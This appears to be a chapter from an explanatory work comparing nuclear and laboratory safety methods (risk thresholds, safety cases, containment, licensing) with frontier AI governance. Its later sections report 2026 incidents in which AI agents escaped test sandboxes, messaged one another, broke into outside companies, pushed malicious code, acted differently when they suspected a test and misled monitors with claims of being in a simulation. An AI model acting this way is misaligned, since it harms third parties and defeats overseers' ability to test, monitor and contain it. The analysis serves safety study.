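*Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the nuclear industry, compared plants' own risk studies. The Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee had the same design and owner, yet Watts Bar was originally estimated to be about 13 times more likely to have an accident. After some recalculation, it was only twice as likely. If analysts' choices can make such similar plants differ by a factor of 13, a figure of 1 in 50,000 for one plant doesn't prove that it is safer than another at 1 in 20,000. The studies are more useful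 for finding a plant's weakest points, such as a badly placed switchboard, which stand out regardless of the overall estimate.

### What the record of meltdowns shows

A small chance per reactor can become a fairly large one across the world's fleet. If each of about 420 reactors just met the benchmark, the expected rate would be:

420 reactors × 1/10,000 per year = 0.042 core damage accidents per year

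That is about one every 24 years. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the benchmark rate implies about two such accidents. There have been three major ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so five cores have been ruined in total, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years.

When two accidents are expected, three is unremarkable, since chance alone would produce three or more about a third of the time. Counting the three Fukushima cores separately raises the total to five. Chance would produce five or more only about 5 per cent of the time, but the Fukushima cores were not independent, since one wave disabled them all. The count also depends on how an accident is defined. Some fuel melted at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, and with those included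 the record looks clearly worse than the benchmark.

The record is harder to reconcile with more optimistic estimates. If the average reactor's core damage frequency were 1 in 50,000 a year, the chance of three or more accidents by now would be under 1 per cent. However, most of the reactors that melted down never had a good risk study, and Western regulators would not have licensed Chernobyl's design. The gap is therefore better evidence about the fleet than about any well-studied modern plant. For the public, the fleet is what counts, and a regulator who wanted only one meltdown a century would need the average frequency to be about 1 in 42,000 a year.

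### Laboratories rely on judgement

No comparable number exists for laboratories. Biologists sort pathogens into four risk groups, from organisms that do not make healthy adults ill (group 1) to those that cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually no treatment (group 4). The researcher and the institution's biosafety committee use the risk group to choose an initial biosafety level, then adjust it for the work itself, because growing litres of a virus is more dangerous than examining a killed sample. This is sensible, but a committee can conclude that one experiment needs more protection than another without anyone having said what chance of an outbreak would be too high.

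Scientists' estimates of that chance have differed by a factor of more than a million. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the probability that work on enhanced flu viruses would cause a pandemic at 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory per year, or once every 1,000 to 10,000 years for each laboratory. Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam did such work, replied that it should happen far less often than once in 33 billion years. They disagreed mainly over whether to use the general record of infections in high-containment laboratories or to allow for the particular precautions at Rotterdam.

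The most thorough attempt came from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that NIH hired during a pause in federal funding for some of this research. Its *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016), about a thousand pages long, follows an accident step by step, much as an event tree does, from a spill or a torn glove to an infected worker, a local outbreak and perhaps a pandemic. The analysts could not find good data on how often people make mistakes in laboratories, although these were fairly ordinary data that laboratories could have collected. They concluded that they could not reliably predict absolute accident rates, and mostly compared enhanced pathogens with natural ones. Their method can show which experiments would add most to the risk, but not whether the total risk is acceptable.

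### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. British nuclear operators must write one and keep it up to date. A safety case starts with a claim, for example that losing outside power will not damage the core. The argument might be that the generators will start, and if they don't, a pump that needs no electricity can cool the core until power returns. The evidence might be test records for the generators, calculations of how fast the core heats up, and an inspection of whether one flood could reach both systems. The regulator looks for flaws, but the operator must show that the system is safe, so a missing calculation counts against the operator.

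The best-known failure of a safety case came from military aviation. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire after refuelling in mid-air over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, and should have found that fuel could leak onto a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years. The company had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent unclassified, and the Ministry of Defence accepted the safety case. Haddon-Cave called it a paperwork exercise. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who operate the equipment write them. He also suggested calling them "risk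 cases" so that authors would look for danger rather than reassurance.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that formal compliance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge among Japanese nuclear operators before Fukushima. Whoever writes a safety case must argue that the system is safe, and so has a reason to collect evidence for that conclusion. A safety case therefore needs a reader with the time, expertise and authority to reject it.

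### Why AI companies set limits on capability

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a given harm over a given time, such as the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds. A company might, for instance, require stronger safeguards against misuse and theft once a model could substantially help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are graded sets of such safeguards.

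The main reason AI companies set thresholds for capability rather than risk is that capability is easier to measure. A company can test whether a model solves problems that arise in weapons work. To estimate the risk, it would also have to know how many people want such a weapon, how many of them would get past the safeguards, how often they would succeed and how many people they would kill. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung made this case in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), when only three companies had published policies with capability thresholds. By the following year, capability thresholds were the most common approach in companies' safety frameworks, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

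A capability threshold does not show how much risk remains once safeguards are in place. Two companies with equally capable models can apply the same threshold and still face very different risks if one has better security. The threshold also does not show whether anyone outside the company would accept the remaining risk. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and finds that governments in those industries usually decide what level of risk is acceptable and developers must demonstrate that they meet it. AI companies mostly set the acceptable level themselves and make their own judgment of whether they meet it.

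In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed a compromise in which companies would choose a risk threshold, use it to set capability thresholds, and base everyday decisions on the capability thresholds until risk estimates became more reliable. They thought regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds. *Affirmative Safety*, a proposal from the same year by Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and others, would require developers of high-risk AI to show that their work kept risks below limits set by society. The evidence would cover how a model behaves, how it works inside and how it was trained, as well as the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

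*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Siméon Campos and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn a risk threshold into a working rule. A company first states the risk it will tolerate. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and sets how strong its safeguards must be once a model reaches that score. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a cyberattack that kills a thousand people, and analysts believe that a model above a certain score would raise the chance to 1 in 100 if it had no safeguards. The safeguards must then cut the risk by at least 99 per cent. The 1 in 100 is a guess, but critics can challenge it because it is stated. When a company sets only a capability threshold, its choice of score rests on the same guess, left unstated.

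Brian Judge, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell were less willing to accept measurements of behaviour. In *When code isn't law* (2025), one of the works in Hatz's review, they argued that engineers cannot check today's models against a specification as they can an aircraft or a reactor, because a model's behaviour emerges from training and nobody designs it line by line. They wanted an expert agency with licensing powers to contain the risks of such models, and governments to support research into systems whose safety can be proved mathematically. That would be a much higher standard than any nuclear plant meets, since nobody has proved a reactor safe. If regulators had required such proof in the 1950s, there would have been no nuclear industry.

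### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's periodic risk reports are the nearest thing in frontier AI to a published safety case, but their aim is to describe how much risk exists, whereas a safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), partly because the models were not capable enough to do much harm.

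Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had grown to 186 pages by August 2026. One part deals with misalignment, which roughly means a model acting in ways that a reasonable person who understood the situation would object to. It lists eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company. The argument resembles an event tree. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic considers the probability that it occurs, the harm it would do and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. But it mostly grades these in words such as "low" and "somewhat unlikely", which can't be multiplied to estimate the overall risk.

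The argument also depends heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Anthropic relies on this claim to conclude that there is probably no serious misalignment, since it found none, and to argue that staff would catch a misaligned model in time. The company acknowledges that if the claim is false, many of its other claims fail too. In a nuclear study, such an error would count as a common cause of failure, like a flood that reaches every pump.

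Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the report covered an internal model that was somewhat more capable than anything on sale and that the company did not intend to release.

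In October 2026 Nikola Jurkovic, Tim Hua and Beth Barnes of METR published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

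This is weak reassurance. If a plant were safe only because its reactor was small, the argument would no longer hold once the owner built a bigger one, and AI companies build bigger models every few months. The review was also fairly light. METR worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of it, although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions.

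METR has been more willing to disagree about whether AI could soon automate research and development. In May 2026, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The models had reached the top of the available tests, so the judgement rested largely on a survey of 16 staff. METR had far more access to internal data for the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, it agreed that the risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

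A threshold should be specific enough that two evaluators with the same information would agree on whether a model has crossed it, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* recommends. This threshold evidently was not. Anthropic had also reworded its thresholds since the previous report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz found the new wording on automated research acceptable, but worried that the biological weapons threshold now considered only whether a model could replace scarce human experts. He expects any leading company to move a line if its model technically crosses it without seeming dangerous, and to act on an obvious danger even if the wording doesn't cover it. The willingness to act is reassuring, but moving the line removes most of the value of having set it in advance.

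### Models that suspect a test

A pump behaves the same way whether or not an engineer is testing it, but an AI model may not. Many current models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test will seem safer than it is. There is a precedent in Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. This came to light after researchers measured the exhaust on the road.

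Passing a test can be much weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models recognise that they are being tested. Suppose that 1 model in 100 is dangerous, that safe models always pass and that the test catches nine in ten dangerous models. A model that passes then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models usually recognise the test, so that it catches only one in ten, the chance after a pass is about 9 in 1,000, barely lower than the 10 in 1,000 before the test. Mowshowitz likewise argues that awareness undermines Anthropic's alignment tests most when a model really is dangerous. Anthropic's report acknowledges as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

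The evidence from 2026 is hard to interpret. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into accepting malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better when the institute repeated the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree over whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being evaluated.

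A model's statements about its situation are not conclusive evidence either. In another set of incidents, a model attacking real systems repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that the model had clear evidence that it was not in one, and that its actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the record to make the real setting more obvious, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. An evaluator who trusted the model's statements would have attributed the attacks to an innocent mistake.

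Developers can make their tests more realistic, or study what happens inside a model instead of what it writes. They can also monitor it in real use, which is how the Volkswagen fraud was discovered, but this only works if someone is checking what the model does. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during an evaluation and hacked real websites on three occasions, and that the company did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

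### Numbers without a record of failures

Critics of numerical limits for AI argue that developers lack a long record of failures, like the nuclear industry's, from which to calculate risk. Hackers and terrorists, unlike earthquakes, also adapt to safeguards. A figure such as 1 in 10,000 might therefore only make a guess look authoritative, and a company would be tempted to underestimate the risk.

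This is a good argument against treating today's estimates as precise, but AI developers, unlike reactor engineers, can run the same system tens of thousands of times. If a model has probability *p* of failing in each run, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. Around 30,000 runs without a failure would therefore support a claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Developers can use this method to measure how often an agent tries to leave its sandbox and how often a monitor catches it. The result holds only for conditions like those of the test, and only if the model doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. It is little help in estimating the risk of a rare catastrophe that depends on what many people do over a year.

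Regulators can also assess safety without probabilities, as they did for the first American power reactors. In its policy on probabilistic methods, the NRC (1995) describes this older, "deterministic" approach, in which regulators consider a set of challenges to safety and decide how a plant should deal with each. Regulators could likewise require an AI company to show what would happen if an agent escaped its sandbox, a thief copied the weights or a customer got around the model's refusals. This is probably the more practical starting point, since it doesn't require forecasting how often these events will happen.

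But the list may leave out the accident that occurs, so a company that has prepared for everything on it may still be unprepared. American regulators once concentrated on the sudden break of a reactor's largest pipe. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk. But the study had poor data, and a review panel found in 1978 that it had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and leaked coolant, and the operators mistakenly reduced the flow of emergency cooling water.

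## Containment and independent layers of protection

About half the core melted at Three Mile Island, but very little radioactive material reached the public, mainly because the reactor stood inside a strong, sealed building. Containment means keeping a hazard inside a boundary, which may be a steel vessel, a sealed room or a computer cut off from the internet. Defence in depth means having several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure causes a disaster. Some layers may contain the hazard, while others make an accident less likely (operator training) or limit the harm afterwards (an evacuation plan). A laboratory that relies on one excellent wall has containment but no defence in depth. Brakes, seat belts and ambulances together provide defence in depth without containment, because they protect people without keeping cars off the road.

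### A reactor's barriers

In a typical water-cooled reactor, radioactive material has to pass four barriers to get out. The first is the fuel itself, a hard ceramic that traps most of the radioactive products of splitting atoms. The second is the cladding, the sealed metal tubes that hold the fuel pellets. The third is the steel vessel that contains the tubes, with walls roughly 20 centimetres thick, and its pipes, which together hold the cooling water. The corrosion at Davis-Besse had almost opened a hole in this barrier. The fourth is the containment building, usually reinforced concrete about a metre thick.

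The four barriers are not fully independent, because overheating threatens all of them. Fuel without cooling water gets hot enough for the cladding to react with steam, which releases hydrogen and more heat. The fuel then melts and may melt through the vessel, while steam and hydrogen build up pressure in the building. Operators therefore depend on further layers of protection, the pumps and generators that keep the core cool. Chernobyl's design had no full containment building, so the explosion that broke open the reactor exposed the core to the open air.

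### The four biosafety levels

Each biosafety level in the American manual includes the precautions of the levels below it. The table gives the main additions.

| Level | Typical agent | Practice | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Hand-washing, no food, care with needles | Coats and gloves | A door and a sink |
| BSL-2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted entry, warning signs, training on the particular agent | Safety cabinets for work that causes splashes or airborne droplets | Self-closing doors, a way to sterilise waste |
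| BSL-3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | All open work done inside a cabinet, health checks for staff | Respirators where needed | Two sets of doors, sealed surfaces, air that flows inward |
| BSL-4 | Ebola virus | A change of clothes on entry, a shower on leaving | Full-body suits with their own air supply, or fully sealed cabinets | A separate building or isolated zone, filtered air, treated liquid waste |

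A safety cabinet is a partly enclosed bench that draws air away from the worker and filters it. Safety depends mostly on what people do at the lower biosafety levels, and increasingly on fans, filters and seals at the higher ones. This equipment also protects a tired or careless worker, but it needs electricity.

In June 2007, lightning struck around a new BSL-4 building at the CDC in Atlanta. Both the main and the backup power failed, which stopped the fans that kept air flowing inward. According to the Government Accountability Office, construction workers digging next door had cut a buried cable that grounded the electrical system. The laboratory had not yet opened and held no live agents.

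### Why layers fail together

Suppose that a hazard has three layers around it, and each fails one time in 100 when it is needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that defeats all three at once. That cause alone produces a total failure once in 1,000 times:

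1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000

The remaining failures coincide less than once in a million, so they hardly affect the total. The protection is about a thousand times more likely to fail than it seemed, although every layer is as reliable as before. Adding a fourth layer exposed to the same cause would barely help. Reducing the portion of failures that share a cause from a tenth to a hundredth would cut the risk to about 1 in 10,000. For this reason, engineers prefer backups that differ from each other, such as a diesel generator and a steam-driven pump, to two copies of the same machine.

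After the tsunami, only one of Fukushima Daiichi's 13 diesel generators could still supply power, and it kept two of the six reactors cool. Several of the others were in basements. Two more stayed dry, but the wave flooded the switchboards that connected them to the plant. The plant's owner had planned for a wave of about 6 metres, and the tsunami was about 14 metres high. In 2008 the owner's engineers had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible.

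The backups that worked differently did delay the damage. At Unit 2, a steam-driven pump ran for almost three days without outside power, whereas the core of Unit 1 melted within hours. But the units also shared a weakness in their exhaust system. Hydrogen from Unit 3 flowed through it into Unit 4, whose building exploded even though its core held no fuel. The Onagawa plant was closer to the centre of the earthquake, but its builders had put the reactors on higher ground, and the reactors shut down safely.

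The 2007 foot-and-mouth release at Pirbright, in southern England, resulted from a failure between two layers of protection. A government-funded research institute and a private vaccine company, Merial, shared the site and worked with the virus under the strictest category of containment for animal diseases. The laboratories treated their waste water first, and a shared plant then treated it with caustic soda to kill any remaining virus. Between the two treatments, the water ran through old underground pipes with cracks, invading tree roots and badly sealed manholes.

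Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from these pipes during heavy rain, and that builders' lorries had carried contaminated mud off the site along a road past the first infected farm. The outbreak reached eight farms. Those responsible for the site had known for several years that the drains needed work but had not agreed on who should pay. Even if the final treatment plant was working perfectly, it could not treat water that leaked out before reaching it.

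### Safety levels for AI models

In September 2023, Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for catastrophic risk. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the language models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite, still rested on a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

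The company first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The protections include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who can get around the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights. Most of these are what biologists call biosecurity, because they stop people from reaching the hazard. ASL-3 is named after the biosafety levels, however, and most of what BSL-3 adds protects people from exposure to the hazard.

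In the February 2026 rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. However, its recommendations for the industry no longer use numbered levels and instead ask developers to make "a strong argument" that their models will not cause particular kinds of catastrophe, because Anthropic could not say in detail which tests and safeguards later models would need. The company also stopped promising to meet the full recommendations regardless of what its competitors do. It reasoned that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, judged in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was better on balance to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments that the company would not follow in practice.

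Anthropic can redefine its own ASL-3 requirements, which a laboratory cannot do with BSL-3. The company's list of revisions (Anthropic, 2026) shows that on 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first put the standard into effect. The change may have been realistic, since such insiders are very hard to stop, but it also made the standard easier to meet.

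AI safety levels also differ from biosafety levels in when they can be assigned. A microbiologist who orders a tuberculosis culture knows which precautions it needs before it arrives. An AI developer trains a model and then tests how dangerous it is, so the model exists for some time, perhaps with staff using it, before anyone can assign it a level. Biologists sometimes face the same problem with a sample from an unexplained outbreak or a virus they have altered. They normally start with strict containment and relax it once they know more.

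When AI developers test a model's hacking ability, they remove safeguards that customers' versions carry, because they want to measure everything the model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. In 2026, three organisations found that their test environments were not properly contained.

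### The incidents of 2026

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how AI agents bypassed the isolation of their sandboxes. In May, OpenAI was training several research models in sandboxes, many of which had no internet access, and the agents in these were not supposed to communicate with each other. But they could install software from an internal service that had its own internet connection, and they found ways to use that service to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

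An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board. Staff rebuilt the service by 8 July and restarted the tests. The agents regained internet access the same day, through different flaws, and by 10 July they had turned to Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. The agents also took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR's investigation found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 used the message board.

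Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, helped by its own AI-based monitoring, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security alert came three days later, and the company began stopping the tests that day, 11 days after the agents regained internet access and nearly eight weeks after they first had it.

OpenAI relied on the same software service to separate the agents from one another and from the internet. This service was a common cause of failure, much like the flooded switchboards at Fukushima. OpenAI had another layer of protection, monitoring the written reasoning of many of its models, but it did not cover these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This estimate is plausible but perhaps generous, since OpenAI improved its monitors after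 studying what these agents did. In its technical report, OpenAI lists among its lessons that security controls must be "independent of one another".

In Anthropic's case, the agents could reach outside systems because a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, the outside firm that built the test environments, had left those environments connected to the internet. The models had been told in their instructions that there was no connection. In one test, Claude attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, it published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed within about an hour, and then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. In the third, it scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

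Nobody noticed the three incidents at the time, including the two victims Anthropic later reached. Anthropic found them, the earliest from April, in a July search of 141,006 test runs, and it halted its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the search. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records the first search had missed. In that case the model could not abort its task and then broke into outside systems.

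No one at either company stopped any of these attacks while it was under way. One model stopped by itself after concluding that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from points in the record. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

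Like the owners of the drain at Pirbright, Anthropic and Irregular shared a boundary, and neither made sure it was sound. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had depended mainly on one safeguard, which was setting up the test environment correctly. Anthropic has since added a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and it asks outside testers to check the isolation before every evaluation. It also wants the instructions to tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than that it has no access, which may be false.

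The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026) stresses that AISI's agents did not escape from a sandbox, because the testers had given them internet access to make the test realistic. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

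On 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, by far the quickest response of the three, though the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran, and in effect had relied on the models restraining themselves and on people outside the institute being cautious. It admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

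### A hazard that acts and can be copied

The OpenAI agents looked for gaps in their containment, which radioactive steam does not do, and when staff closed one route the agents found another. This changes how to interpret a failure rate. A worn seal fails at much the same rate however often anyone tests it, whereas an agent that finds a flaw can use it every time and may tell other agents. Over 30,000 runs, agents will probably find a gap that only one run in 10,000 would reveal. Developers do run tests on that scale. Anthropic's first three incidents came from six runs, about 1 in every 23,500 it searched.

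Nuclear and biological safety offer little help with this kind of hazard, but nuclear security offers more because guards have always had to think about intruders who look for weak points. The NRC tests power plants with mock attacks. Similarly, Anthropic now asks its testing partners to have a model try to break out of the sandbox, under supervision and without internet access, before the real evaluation begins.

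Copying makes independence harder to achieve because copies of a model share its behavioural flaws, much as pumps from a faulty batch share a defect. The problem may extend to AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Anthropic found that new monitors designed to review a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claim to be in a simulation misled the monitor too. Its live blocking monitors did reliably catch such behaviour. AISI's alert came from monitoring network traffic, which is a more independent layer than a second model that reads the first one's explanations, because those explanations cannot affect it.

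An agent is easier to contain than a virus in one respect. In the incidents Anthropic reported in July, no model copied itself out, and the other accounts mention no theft of weights. The agents acted on outside systems, but the models stayed on computers that the developers or testers controlled, so stopping the runs stopped the agents. Closing a laboratory, by contrast, does not stop a virus that has already infected cattle. Stopping a run can still leave behind things such as stolen credentials or, in AISI's test, accounts and notes that later agents found and used.

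If a model's weights got out, most of this advantage would disappear. Radioactive material decays and farmers can slaughter an infected herd, but anyone with the weights and enough computing power can make more copies, and the developer cannot recall them. Containing an AI model therefore involves two boundaries, one around what the agent can reach and one around the weights. The boundary around the weights deserves the stronger protection because a breach there may be permanent, while a breach of the agent's boundary may be serious but can usually be stopped.

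Containment also limits a product's usefulness more in AI than in nuclear power. A reactor generates just as much electricity with its containment building sealed, but customers buy AI agents to browse the web, write to colleagues and change files, which requires access to outside systems. Developers can therefore isolate a model far more completely during testing than in deployment, where they have to rely on limited permissions, monitoring and the model's own behavior.

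Sources differ on how far to rely on a model's conduct. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the OpenAI incident, and researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think that better security controls alone will not prevent a repeat. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to behave well when the other layers fail. AISI holds that good containment should not depend on whether a model chooses to test its limits. These positions are compatible if developers train for restraint but build the sandbox as though that training had failed. Otherwise, one flaw in training could remove two layers at once, the model's restraint and any part of the sandbox that relied on it.

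Some experts also dispute the idea that the agents rebelled. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, as saying that OpenAI's agent had done what it was asked to do and had cheated. The distinction made little difference to Hugging Face, but it suggests an easy way to help prevent such incidents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding models for reporting that they are stuck, would take away much of their reason to look for a way out.

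Cutting the physical connection would protect better than any software setting because it would still work if the software failed, just as a steam-driven backup pump still works when the electricity fails. Testers could load the necessary programs onto the machines beforehand, though this would take time and make the tests less realistic. But agents usually act in one place while the model runs in another, so even the strict sandbox that Anthropic now recommends keeps one connection open to the service that runs the model.

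## Licensing: permission before the work begins

A licence is permission that someone must obtain before starting an activity, and that an authority can refuse, attach conditions to or withdraw. A company needs this permission from the government before it loads fuel into a reactor. OpenAI and Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to run the 2026 tests in which their agents broke into other people's systems.

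A licence differs from several similar but weaker arrangements in that an authority can refuse permission before the work starts. A company with a duty to notify tells an authority what it plans to do and may then go ahead. Registration puts the company on a list. Certification means an assessor has confirmed that a product or organisation meets a standard, which may be voluntary. A published standard only describes good practice.

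Official names are a poor guide to whether permission is required. American laboratories "register" to hold select agents, but the government can turn them down, so this registration is in effect a licence. The NRC "certifies" reactor designs for 15 years at a time, but a certificate alone does not allow anyone to build a reactor. One regime can also contain several of these arrangements. A British nuclear company needs a licence to operate, but it only has to notify the regulator when a stake of 5 per cent or more in the company changes hands.

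### Permission to build and run a reactor

Nearly every American power reactor now running was licensed in the two steps described in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. The company first applies for a construction permit and submits a report on the site, the preliminary design and the accidents the plant might face. NRC staff review topics ranging from local earthquakes to emergency plans. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also reviews the application, but a new rule will concentrate its work on novel designs and significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). A board of one lawyer and two technical experts then holds a public hearing, which members of the public can ask to join as full parties.

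The permit allows the company to build the plant but not run it. To run it, the company needs an operating licence, which the NRC grants only after reviewing the final design and the operating procedures. Since 1989 a company has been able to apply instead for a combined licence to build and operate a plant. The NRC must still confirm that the finished plant has passed a list of inspections and tests before allowing it to operate.

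The NRC can therefore still refuse permission after a company has spent billions. In January 1984 a licensing board refused an operating licence for the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it had no confidence in the owner's checks on its contractors' work. The owner got the licence later that year, after more inspections and hearings.

Reactor operators also need individual licences. The NRC's *Reactor Operator Licensing* explains that candidates must pass a written exam and an operating test, and that the exam for senior operators also measures whether they can direct others. A licence lasts six years and is valid only for the plant it names.

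After a plant opens, its owner needs a licence amendment for some changes, such as running the reactor at higher power. Under a screening rule called 50.59, the owner may make other changes without NRC approval unless they would, for instance, more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident or create a kind of accident that nobody had analysed. The owner makes this judgement itself, and NRC inspectors may check it later.

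Southern California Edison relied on rule 50.59 when it installed redesigned steam generators at its San Onofre plant. In January 2012, a tube leaked in one reactor's new generators, about a year after that reactor had restarted. Inspections of both reactors found unexpected wear in thousands of tubes, and the company permanently closed the plant in 2013. AI developers change their models far more often than utilities change steam generators, so an AI licence would need a similar rule. Developers would be tempted to classify large changes as small ones.

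In Britain, a single licence can cover a nuclear site for its whole life. Under the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, only a corporate body can hold a licence and nobody can transfer it, so a company that takes over a site has to apply for its own. The regulator, ONR, expects the new operator to keep most of the existing staff at first because they know the plant (*Licensing nuclear installations*, 2026).

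The company needs its licence before it pours the first concrete that matters for nuclear safety. At that stage the ONR mainly assesses whether the site is suitable and the organisation competent. The detailed safety case can come later because the licence normally carries 36 standing conditions, which the ONR can use to set hold points that the company may not pass without consent. Typical hold points come before the first structural concrete, the arrival of nuclear fuel and the first chain reaction. The ONR can also withdraw consent, according to its *Licence condition handbook*.

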